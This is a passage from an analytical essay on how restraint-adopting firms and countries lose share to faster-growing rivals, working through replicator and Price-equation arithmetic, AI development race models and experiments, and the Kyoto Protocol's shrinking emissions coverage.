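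If 2% of adopters leave each year, the share settles at one third instead. At that level, adopters gain 4 points a year from conversion and lose 3.3 to dilution and 0.7 to exit. Without a growth gap, the same conversion and exit rates would produce a share of 75%, so in this example exit alone is a small problem and slower growth causes most of the damage.

Robert Rowthorn's model of religion and fertility also allows people to switch from the belief they inherited to the opposite one. According to *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating*, the probability of switching depends on both their current belief and their genetic predisposition. Companies and states presumably also differ in how easy they are to persuade. If the easiest convert first, *c* will fall over time, and so will the share at which adopters can hold out. If *c* fell from 6% to 3%, that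 share would halve to 20%.

### Conversion by imitation

A constant *c* means that non-adopters convert at the same rate however few adopters there are. That makes sense if non-adopters are responding to something outside the group, such as new scientific evidence or an accident. But actors often accept a limit because others have. Each non-adopter is then more likely to convert when there are more adopters to imitate, so the conversion term becomes *k* × *s*(1 − *s*), where *k* measures how readily non-adopters imitate.

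Conversion and dilution now have the same form, so they combine into (*k* − *d*) × *s*(1 − *s*). Restraint spreads to everyone if *k* is larger than *d* and dies out if *k* is smaller. Unlike a steady flow of converts, imitation alone produces no stable share between these two extremes.

The table below compares the two kinds of conversion for a group that starts with 60% and faces a 15-point gap, with no exit.

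| Conversion | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 7% | Under 0.1% |
| Steady, *c* = 0.06 | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Imitation, *k* = 0.06 | 38% | 20% | 2% |
| Imitation, *k* = 0.18 | 67% | 73% | 87% |

The second and third rows use the same number but lead to opposite outcomes. Under imitation, adopters attract new members by example, so recruitment falls as their share falls, just when they need it.

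Small changes also have very different effects in the two cases. Raising a steady *c* from 0.06 to 0.07 moves the final share from 40% to 47%. Raising *k* from 0.14 to 0.16 makes restraint eventually dominate instead of dying out, although the first few years would look almost the same. If 2% of adopters leave each year, *k* has to exceed 0.17 for restraint to survive, and even at 0.18 its final share is only one third.

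Most real cases probably involve some of both. Frank Bass's model of how consumer products spread includes buyers who respond to outside influences and buyers who imitate other buyers, and the imitation rate is typically about ten times the rate for outside influences. But people may be slower to copy a sacrifice than to copy the purchase of a new television, which benefits the buyer.

With both kinds of conversion, the share settles at *c*/(*d* − *k*), as long as *c* + *k* is less than *d*. A steady conversion rate of 0.02 and an imitation rate of 0.10 again give 40%. A small, steady flow of converts from outside can therefore sustain a norm that would die out if it relied on imitation alone.

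The spread of small families is a real case in which imitation seems to have outweighed a growth gap. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* reports that, in the most cited explanations from cultural evolution, people copied the small families of prestigious people. It also describes a theory that relatives encourage one another to have children slightly more than other people do. Under this theory, large families can remain the norm where people deal mostly with kin, while schools, migration and paid work bring in other influences. If this theory is right, *k* depends heavily on how much adopters and non-adopters mix.

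Mathematical models show that a trait can spread even if it reduces fertility. *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* cites work by Fogarty and colleagues in which such a trait could spread to the whole population, but that trait also improved survival.

### The replicator equation

The share formula is a special case of the replicator equation, the standard tool for studying how competing types of behaviour spread. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) set the growth rate of a type's share equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. With only two types, the first type's share, *s*, changes at a rate of *s*(1 − *s*) times its payoff minus the second type's payoff. If each type's payoff is its own growth rate and the difference is a constant −*d*, the result is the share formula.

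The payoffs can also depend on how common each type is, so the growth gap may change as adopters gain or lose share. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that two types can then have three kinds of outcome, apart from the trivial case in which nothing changes. One type may always take over, the starting shares may determine which type takes over, or the two may settle into a stable mixture. A stable mixture would arise, for example, if a fifth of customers insisted on a careful supplier, because adopters' disadvantage would vanish once their share had fallen to 20%.

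Suppose insurers penalise careless companies only when careful ones hold more than half the market. If the careful companies start with 60%, they will take over, but if they start with 45%, they will disappear. A single bad year could decide which happens, so it would make sense to protect their share early. With a steady flow of converts, they would recover from a temporary loss without that protection.

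Hofbauer and Sigmund also use a constant inflow, adding a small "immigration" term as a step in a proof to keep every type from vanishing. The steady conversion rate *c* does the same for adopters.

The replicator equation also covers imitation of success. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) models individuals who occasionally compare their latest payoff with that of someone chosen at random. If the other person did better, the individual may copy their behaviour, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. Fontanari shows that in a very large population this process leads to the replicator equation, even though nobody has grown or had offspring.

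A smoothly falling share is therefore poor evidence of dilution. The curve can look the same whether non-adopters outgrow adopters (dilution) or adopters see non-adopters doing better and copy them (exit). The curves match only if the population is large and, as Fontanari notes, the probability of copying is proportional to the payoff difference. With twelve AI companies, they could easily differ.

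### Telling dilution from weakening

One way to tell these processes apart is to track each actor's conduct as well as its size. The Price equation does this for the average of any trait. *The 'algebra of evolution'* explains that an average depends on how common each class is and on the value within each class, so it can change only if one of those changes.

Suppose an inspector scores how strict every company's safety practice is. Let *q* be a company's share of the industry, *z* its score, and *w* its new share divided by its old one. The old average is the sum of *qz* over all companies. If each score changes by Δ*z*, the new average is the sum of *qw*(*z* + Δ*z*). Subtracting one from the other gives

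change in average = sum of *q*(*w* − 1)*z* + sum of *qw*Δ*z*

The first sum, which biologists call selection, is the effect of changes in companies' shares, with their conduct held fixed. The second is the effect of changes in their conduct, weighted by their new shares. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the same result but writes the first sum as a covariance, a measure of how much growth and the trait vary together.

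In the running example, suppose adopters score 80 and non-adopters score 20. When adopters have a 60% share, the average is 56. Ten years later, their share has fallen to 25% and they have weakened their practice, which lowers their score to 60, so the average is 30. If nobody had changed their conduct, the shift in shares alone would have lowered the average to 35. This dilution therefore accounts for 21 of the 26 points lost, and weaker practice accounts for the other 5.

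The decline can reasonably be divided another way. Weakening counts for little above because the equation weights it by the adopters' final share of 25%. If it is weighted by their original share of 60%, the same 20-point drop in adopters' scores accounts for 12 points, leaving 14 for dilution. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) describes advantages and drawbacks of both methods, while the philosopher Samir Okasha strongly favours using the original share because it keeps growth out of the term for changes in conduct. The standard method, which uses the final share, can hide some changes completely. A company that abandoned every safeguard and then went bankrupt would contribute nothing to that term, because its final share is zero.

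*Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* points out that the Price equation covers learning and culture as well as biology, and that a type's share of the population is a special case. If every adopter scores 1 and every non-adopter scores 0, the average score is *s*. The first sum is then dilution, and the second is conversion minus exit. These scores don't capture weakening, because a company that has relaxed its limit still scores 1.

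Gardner stresses that the equation follows from definitions and would need further assumptions to yield a forecast. Critics have compared it to saying that a team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. The equation also does not identify causes, so the 21 points include any growth that non-adopters would have had anyway. But it does distinguish two ways competition could lower standards, by shrinking careful companies or by making them less careful.

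### When a smaller share matters

A fall from 60% to 25% matters more or less depending on how individual conduct combines to produce a result for everyone. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three possibilities for public goods, which are benefits that nobody can be kept from enjoying. The result may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the smallest effort (the "weakest link") or on the largest (the "best shot").

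Greenhouse gas emissions add up. Suppose that without any limit adopters would emit 60 units a year and non-adopters 40. A limit that halves adopters' emissions then removes 30 of the 100 units. If non-adopters' emissions grow at a continuously compounded 15% a year while adopters' unrestrained emissions stay flat, the unrestrained total after ten years would be 239 units, and adopters' share would be 25%. The limit would still remove 30 units, but only 13% of the total. Even if adopters stopped emitting altogether, the world would still emit 179 units, far more than it did at the start.

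The shares in this example are shares of what everyone would emit without the limit. Adopters' share of actual emissions drops from 60% to 43% as soon as they make their cut. The limit is meant to cause that drop, so it doesn't count as dilution.

An engineered pathogen is closer to a weakest-link problem, because one careless laboratory may be enough to start a pandemic. In a pure weakest-link case, the fall in the adopters' share from 60% to 25% makes no difference, since they could not prevent the harm even at 60%. In reality, the number of careless laboratories also matters. Suppose six of ten laboratories accept a safety limit, and each of the other four has a 1% chance of causing an outbreak in a given year. The yearly risk is then about 4%. If the industry grows to 24 laboratories and only the same six accept the limit, their share falls to 25% and the yearly risk rises to about 17%.

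Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link problems, in which the least careful member determines the outcome for everyone. As long as all members want a good outcome, they have little reason to shirk, because they know nobody else can make up for their own lapse. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that, as theory predicted, people took advantage of others' efforts least in weakest-link games and most in best-shot games, where only the greatest effort counts. But if one laboratory is sure to take no care, extra care elsewhere achieves much less, and adopters may give up long before they lose any share.

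A best-shot public good requires only one successful effort. AI Impacts' *Friendly AI as a global public good* gives the example of asteroid defence, which a single country could provide for everyone and would probably find worth providing. A safety technique that every AI developer can copy is similar. If developers who adopt restraint grow by 10% a year and the others by 25%, the adopters' share still falls from 60% to about 29% in ten years, but they grow to about 2.6 times their original size. A fixed percentage of their revenue would then pay for about 2.6 times as much safety research.

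This is the most hopeful case for a shrinking group, but it could fail in two ways. Non-adopters may decline to copy a technique that is expensive to use. The benefit would then depend on how many actors use it, so the group's share would matter again. Adopters may also fall too far behind to invent anything useful. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) observes that a state with enough resources and incentive may supply a public good whatever others do, but that some safety measures may require advanced AI capabilities. Paying for research that rivals use for free can also widen the growth gap.

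### Where the arithmetic stops working

The formula's weakest assumption is that the gap stays constant. If the gap varies, the outcome depends on its total over the years, so five years at 30 points followed by five at zero leave adopters with the same 25% as ten years at 15. A gap measured over two or three years is therefore a poor guide to the next twenty. Even the virus variants that fit the curve well do not keep a fixed advantage. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* shows that variants that transmit earlier gain most when older strains are spreading fast, while variants that transmit later gain most when those strains are spreading slowly or declining. Likewise, a company that saves money by cutting safety might gain more in a boom, when speed wins customers, than in a slump.

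Decline can also be abrupt. Dattée (2017) found that sales of an old technology often drop suddenly instead of tapering off as standard models predict, and traced the drops to interactions between performance, prices, information and differences among buyers. The equivalent for a restrained developer would be a sudden loss of customers once its products fell noticeably behind.

Mergers cause another kind of sudden change in share. If a non-adopter buys an adopter that holds 10% of the market and drops the adopter's limits, the adopters' share immediately falls from 60% to 50%. Dilution would take 2.7 years to produce the same fall if the two groups' annual growth rates differed by 15 points.

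The contest may also end before the adopters' share has fallen far. Over three years, a 15-point gap in annual growth rates reduces it only from 60% to 49%. If the first developer to reach some capability gains a lasting advantage, a rival with 5% of the market could win by getting there first. Developers who expect this may also change how careful they are as the race tightens, whereas the formula treats their restraint as fixed until they change sides.

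## Models and experiments on races between safe and unsafe developers

Developers may decide how careful to be by watching their rivals, and can then become less careful before they lose any share. Models of technology races cover that decision, but most leave out growth because the developers in them don't reinvest what they win. These models are therefore more useful for understanding weakening than dilution.

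### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *x* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *x* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *x*, whatever precautions the losers took.

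A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, notes that firms may prefer a rival's success to a disaster, perhaps because a disaster would damage the wider economy. In that case *e* is below 1.

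The number *µ* measures how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a small gain if capabilities range up to 10 but a decisive one if they range only up to 0.1.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, two things happen:

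- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *xe* to it, so it gains *εxe*/*µ*.
- It becomes more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting equals the expected harm. This happens at a safety level of *x* = *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety if this value is above 1. Adding teams raises the danger because the gain from cutting stays the same while the expected harm shrinks. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so it worries less about what would happen if it won.

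If every team's capability is public, the danger depends on the leader's lead over the second team, *L*. To overtake, the second team would have to lower its safety below *x* − *L*, where *x* is the leader's safety level, and its chance of success would be no higher than that. If it holds back, it gets (1 − *e*)*x* on average from the leader's success, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Holding back is at least as good when *x* is no more than *L*/*e*, so *L*/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

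There is also an intermediate case in which each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then gamble and strong ones take more care. The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2 and enmity is 1:

| | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

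Two ignorant teams both take full precautions, because neither finds cutting corners worth the risk. Once they can see the gap between them, the leader takes full precautions only if it is ahead by at least 1, which happens a quarter of the time.

Both effects have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. With two teams and both *µ* and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 67% if teams know everyone's capability, 78% if they know only their own, and 50% if they know no one's, including their own.

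In this model, information about capability is dangerous, so inspectors could do harm by revealing how close the race is. The model gives no reason to stop them from inspecting a rival's precautions, because every team already predicts its rivals' safety levels correctly.

The paper suggests merging teams and building trust to reduce enmity. Halving enmity in the two-team race with public capabilities lowers the risk from 42% to 23%. The model also implies that a leader's restraint will weaken as its followers catch up, even if they never pass it. Amodei's warning that American companies cannot slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones follows the same logic.

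### A payoff matrix for the race

Teams in that model choose their precautions once. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, spread the race over many rounds, in each of which two developers choose to be safe or unsafe. Being safe costs *c*. Being unsafe costs nothing and is *s* times as fast. The two developers divide a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speed. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, a developer earns the following in each round:

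| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | *b*/2 − *c* = 1 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2 |

On these numbers alone, a developer does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. That is also true in the usual collective action problem, but here both developers are better off when both are unsafe than when both are safe, so spending on safety gains them nothing.

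Two other features of the model change that. The first developer to complete *W* steps wins a large prize *B*, which rivals share if they finish together. A developer that is always unsafe also has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

Let the prize be 10,000 and the race 100 steps long. Two safe developers share the prize after 100 rounds, which is worth 50 a round to each. An unsafe developer finishes in 67 rounds. Against a safe rival it takes the whole prize, worth 150 a round, and against another unsafe one it gets 75. Adding the market earnings gives:

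| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 152.4 × (1 − *p*) | 77 × (1 − *p*) |

Developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when 51 exceeds 77 × (1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be above about one third. Safe behaviour needs a higher *p* to be the more likely to spread. Players in the model tend to copy others who earn more, much as in the replicator equation but with some randomness, so safety is more likely to prevail if it earns more against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That requires *p* to be above about 78%. When the prize is much larger than market earnings, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*).

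| Chance of disaster | What spreads | What pays developers best if all do it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues see a case for regulating short races only in the middle band. But they measure social welfare as the developers' average payoff, which is why speed can come out best in the model even when the chance of disaster is as high as 30%. They also tried a version in which a disaster hurts the safe rival too. The thresholds for a short race stayed the same, because a safe developer that loses to an unsafe one has little payoff left to lose. Neither version counts harm to anyone outside the race. Counting that harm would make universal safety best at much lower risks and widen the band in which competition produces the wrong result.

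Even when the chance of disaster is above 78%, an industry in which everyone is unsafe can get stuck. At a 90% chance, unsafe developers earn 7.7 a round from racing each other, while a lone safe developer among them earns 0.6. The simulated players escape because they sometimes copy a rival that earns less than they do. When a random change of strategy produces a lone safe developer, others can copy it by chance until there are enough safe developers to earn more than unsafe ones. A real company would have to accept the loss and hope that others followed.

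Safety is less likely to spread when there are more competitors, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who then wins. With five developers, safety spreads only if the chance of disaster is above 94%. By the same formula, the threshold for twelve developers is 98%. In both cases, developers do best if they are all safe once the risk exceeds 33%.

In the model, customers can also discover unsafe conduct. A developer that is found out sells nothing that round, and a safe rival takes the whole market. If the chance of discovery is 50%, a safe developer earns 1.8 from the market against an unsafe rival, more than the 1.5 it would get by being unsafe too. Discovery hardly matters in a 100-step race, because the unsafe developer keeps its progress towards the prize. Even certain discovery would reduce the 152.4 that an unsafe developer earns against a safe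 one by only 2.4.

In a race of a million steps, the prize is worth about 0.01 per round, so market earnings determine the outcome. If unsafe developers have a 50% chance of being discovered, safe development spreads at every level of disaster risk, even below 33%, where developers would earn more if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that it may be right to encourage risk-taking in long races, but this again doesn't account for bystanders.

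The length of the race also determines whether retaliation works. A developer can retaliate by starting out safe and then copying its rival's last move. In a long race with no chance of discovery, this strategy lowers the disaster risk at which safety wins from about 64% to 25%. In a short race it doesn't help, because the rival is already permanently ahead by the time the developer reacts.

### Punishing only those who promised

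Another remedy is to let safe developers slow down unsafe ones. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, suggest that a company could do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. In their model, punishing a rival also slows the punisher. Punishment reduces unsafe conduct in the middle band, but if it slows the punisher little and the target a lot, it also suppresses risk-taking at low risk, where all developers benefit most from speed. Helping careful rivals avoids this side effect but is usually less effective, because developers who accept help without giving any outperform those who give it.

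Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add a promise. Before the race, each of two developers says whether it will commit to being safe. The pact takes effect only if both agree, and only a developer that breaks a pact can be punished. The model has five strategies:

- commit, keep the promise and punish a partner who breaks it
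- commit and keep the promise, but leave punishment to others
- commit and break the promise
- refuse to commit and be openly unsafe
- refuse to commit but be safe anyway

Punishment takes up to 1 unit of speed from a developer that breaks a pact, which would slow it from 1.5 to 0.5. The punisher loses 0.3 units of its own speed if punishment is efficient and 1 unit if it is not.

At low risk, developers who openly refuse pacts dominate. As risk rises through the middle band, developers who commit and punish take over, and then those who act safely without a pact. Each result is close to what benefits developers most at that level of risk. Without pacts, efficient punishment of all unsafe conduct suppresses risk-taking across much of the low-risk band, while inefficient punishment leaves a lot of unsafe conduct in the middle band. Results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

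Pacts can work better than blanket regulation because nobody has to know the risk in advance. A regulator that punishes all unsafe conduct needs to know which risk band the technology is in, and it may find out too late. With pacts, developers choose for themselves whether to commit. At low risk, refusing is profitable and nobody punishes it. In the middle band, refusing stops being profitable because developers who are willing to commit won't act safely against a refuser, so the refuser can't easily beat them.

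This sorting works only if developers themselves suffer the harm from disasters. If most of it falls on other people, refusing can stay profitable at risks the public would not accept, and a blanket rule may be better.

The pact also has, in effect, a competitor clause, which makes a developer's obligations depend on what its rivals do. Its members abandon safety as soon as a rival declines to join. The model therefore supports conditional restraint, but it provides little reassurance for a company that has promised to be careful whatever others do.

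### Well-connected developers

In these simulations, every developer is equally likely to meet and copy any rival. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, instead placed developers on networks where they raced against and copied only their neighbours. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, the results barely changed. On networks where a few hubs had many connections, unsafe conduct was much less common in short races, though it remained a problem in part of the middle band.

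Hubs, the players with many connections, take part in more races, so they earn more in total and their neighbours copy them. Inequality in connections helped because it gave these players more influence. When the researchers divided each player's earnings by its number of connections, most of the benefit disappeared.

The researchers then made the best-connected players permanently safe. In short races, this sharply reduced unsafe conduct among everyone else. In long races, committing only the single best-connected player, 0.1% of the population, to safety was usually enough to make everyone safe. This happened even where the developers would have earned more by being unsafe.

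A committed minority may therefore have disproportionate influence, which counts against the premise that influence follows size. But hubs are influential because they are central, and a restrained developer that grows slowly may lose that position. A network of hundreds of players also poorly represents an industry with about a dozen leading firms.

### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave, whereas models assume that they follow certain rules. They recruited participants online, paired them and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development, with the same market payoffs as above (1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2). A safe move advanced the company one step, and an unsafe move advanced it one and a half steps.

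The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

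At the 90% maximum, two players who were always unsafe for nine rounds could each expect about 7 units, against 59 if both were always safe. Participants in that group still chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The figures from the second round on were:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Expected units if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 7 |

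The researchers had registered a prediction that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the difference was practically zero (−0.03 standard deviations). People's appetite for risk in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced either. The 10% group was about a third of a standard deviation less safe than the others. But the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the maximum risk may not explain the whole difference.

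The rival's last move was a better predictor. Among players who had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe move were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. That would turn an even chance of switching into a 65% chance. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout, the odds were 1.3 times as high, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

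Falling behind had a less consistent effect. After a round in which both players had been safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. This difference was barely significant, and not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just been unsafe themselves, the estimated pattern was reversed, with those ahead more likely to stay unsafe. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its regressions justify. Fernández Domingos and Han also describe these analyses as exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

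The player most relevant to weakening limits is one who has been safe while the rival has not. An adopter being outgrown by a non-adopter is in this position. In the main analysis, the distance between the two players made almost no difference to what that player did, but the rival's conduct made a large difference. This tentatively suggests that adopters weaken their limits more because they see rivals ignoring such limits than because they have lost share. If so, reliable evidence that rivals are being careful could protect restraint even while non-adopters keep growing faster.

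Many participants acted unsafely in the first round, before their rival had done anything, and responded to the rival's conduct only afterwards. Similarly, Anthropic dropped its pause pledge because of a situation it expected.

To make sense of these patterns, the researchers simulated four strategies. Two were always safe and always unsafe. The other two copied the rival's last move, but one opened with a safe move and the other with an unsafe one. When players strongly favoured whatever paid best, the winner depended on the maximum risk:

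- **10%:** always unsafe
- **60%:** open unsafe, then copy
- **90%:** open safe, then copy

The version of the model that best fitted the participants' choices assumed much weaker imitation and frequent random changes of strategy. It reproduces the broad differences between groups but predicts individual choices poorly.

Always being safe was never a stable strategy, because a rival can make one unsafe move, copy its opponent's safe moves from then on and win by half a step. In a nine-round race where the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, that one unsafe move carries only a 10% risk. The strategy of opening with a safe move and then copying the rival succeeds at the 90% maximum because losers cannot suffer setbacks. Against an unsafe rival it stays half a step behind and is better off losing than winning.

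That rule also limits what the experiment can show about laggards. Being unsafe carried no penalty for a player who was behind unless that player caught up. A real developer that lags behind can hurt people through carelessness even if it never catches up. Participants also knew that their choices would harm nobody outside the race.

### What the models leave out

The assumption that matters most in the models of Han and his colleagues is that the winner takes the whole prize, however small its lead. Suppose that being unsafe makes a developer only 1% faster. Developers would then be collectively better off being safe if the chance of disaster exceeded 1%, but safety would not spread until that chance exceeded 67%. The gap is so large because even a tiny advantage wins everything. If a close second still earned a substantial reward, the pressure to cut corners should be much weaker.

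Because of the same feature, it matters greatly whether safety work slows a developer down at all. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the Armstrong model, a participant suggests that developers would need some kinds of safety just to make their systems work in the real world. If such work made careful developers even slightly faster, they would win the prize and there would be no dilemma. Making a model follow instructions reliably does improve the product, but many precautions don't make developers faster, and some, such as delaying a release for months of testing, give rivals more time.

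These models represent customers and governments only as a chance that cheating is discovered or as an institution that slows cheats down, though they could do more. An unsafe developer racing a safe one earns 152.4 a round before any disaster, while a safe developer in the same position earns 51. Being safe would pay better only if disasters, fines and lost customers together took away two thirds of the unsafe developer's expected earnings. Losing the right to sell the winning product might reduce earnings that much, but losing a few customers would not.

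Governments can race too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It adds that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. The models leave out this disagreement by giving everyone the same correct estimate of the risk. In practice, the most optimistic developer may race because it sincerely believes the risk is acceptable, but its rivals will see only that it is racing.

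A few firms that plan ahead also behave differently from a large population of imitators. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the danger of AGI's arrival, depending on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

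Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help under some of the conditions Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider. A merger would reduce the number of racers, which Armstrong and his co-authors also recommended. But if a non-adopter buys an adopter and drops the adopter's limits, the merger may also reduce restraint.

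## Emissions pledges and growth outside them

Climate agreements are the nearest real case to the one Darwin imagined. From 2008 to 2020, some countries had binding limits on their greenhouse gas emissions, while others, including the fastest-growing large economies, had none. Both groups' emissions are on record, so we can work out how much the countries with limits shrank as a share of global emissions, and why.

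### The Kyoto Protocol's shrinking coverage

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. It set targets for the average emissions of 38 industrialised and formerly communist countries over 2008–2012, but none for developing countries.

Growth figures in *The Kyoto Protocol was not a failure* (Trio, 2024) imply that industrialised countries produced about 56% of the world's emissions in 1990, which is roughly the share the treaty would have covered if they had all joined. The United States signed the treaty but, according to the Center for American Progress, never asked the Senate to ratify it. One reason was that the treaty left out China and other fast-growing developing countries, according to *UN conference adopts extension of Kyoto accord* (Ritter, 2012).

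The countries that took part in the Kyoto Protocol's first period produced 38% of world emissions in 1997. Those that accepted targets for the second period, 2013–2020, produced 11% in 2012. Ritter put the share at about 15% when governments agreed to the second period, before Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan dropped out. The European Commission gives 18% for the Protocol but does not say which period the figure covers.

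Canada was the only country to withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol. It had promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2008 they were 24% above it. It gave notice in December 2011, and its environment minister argued that a treaty without the United States and China could not work. Japan had already announced that it would accept no target after 2012, according to notes in the United Nations' *Doha amendment to the Kyoto Protocol*. Russia also declined a post-2012 target. New Zealand stayed in the Protocol but moved its next target to the older UN climate convention, where it would not be binding.

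So coverage fell partly because countries left and partly because the rest of the world grew. Following a group with fixed membership separates the two effects. The table tracks the countries that accepted second-period targets, most of them in the European Union. It sets world emissions in 1990 at 100 units and uses Trio's growth figures, with some rounding.

| | 1990 | 2008–12 | 2013–20 | 2021–22 |
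|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with second-period targets | 17 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Other industrialised countries | 39 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Developing countries | 44 | 89 | 103 | 112 |
| World | 100 | 141 | 153 | 161 |
| Share of countries with second-period targets | 17% | 11% | 9% | 8% |

The growth gap was about 2.75 percentage points a year, enough to halve the group's emissions relative to everyone else's every 25 years. Some of the group's lost share came from cutting its own emissions, as the treaty intended. But if its emissions had stayed at 17 units, its share would still have dropped to about 10%. Growth elsewhere therefore explains roughly seven of the nine percentage points lost.

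However, dilution accounted for less than half of the fall in coverage from 38% to 11%. Industrialised countries lost about a third of their share between 1990 and 2008–12. If all the first-period countries had kept binding targets and lost share at that rate, coverage would have fallen to about 25%. The rest of the drop came from countries that gave up binding targets. This calculation probably overstates dilution because it applies 20 years of lost share to a 15-year interval.

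### Growth that would have happened anyway

By 2013–2020, developing countries' emissions averaged 136% above their 1990 level. The Kyoto limits can have caused very little of this growth.

In the table's units, developing countries' emissions rose by about 59, while the countries with second-period targets cut theirs by about 3. Even if every tonne they cut had reappeared in a developing country (complete leakage), that would account for only about 6% of the growth. The true cut may have been larger, because without limits these countries might have emitted more than they did in 1990. If they would have emitted 10% more, the cut was 5 units, and complete leakage would still explain less than a tenth of the growth. China and India were industrialising and would have done so whether or not Europe had signed a treaty.

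The Kyoto Protocol therefore did little to shrink its members' share beyond the cuts they intended. Growth in other countries mainly reduced how much the members' emissions limit could achieve, however well they kept to it.

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found that all 36 countries that took full part in the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period complied. Nine of them emitted more than they had promised and made up the difference with carbon credits or allowances from elsewhere. Together, the 36 countries beat their target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year.

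The high compliance was less impressive than it sounds. Shishlov and colleagues estimate that formerly communist countries held 2.2 billion tonnes a year of "hot air", spare allowances they had because their economies collapsed after 1990. Downs and his colleagues' warning about high compliance with undemanding treaties fits this case almost exactly.

The later record is better evidence of restraint because the collapse was over by then. Between 2008–12 and 2021–22, the countries with second-period targets cut emissions by about 15%, while other industrialised countries cut theirs by about 2%. Selection may explain part of the difference, since the EU accounted for over 85% of the emissions covered and had its own climate laws.

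### Leakage through trade and fuel prices

Leakage cannot explain the growth of China and India, but it could have cancelled a good part of what the adopters achieved. It works through two channels.

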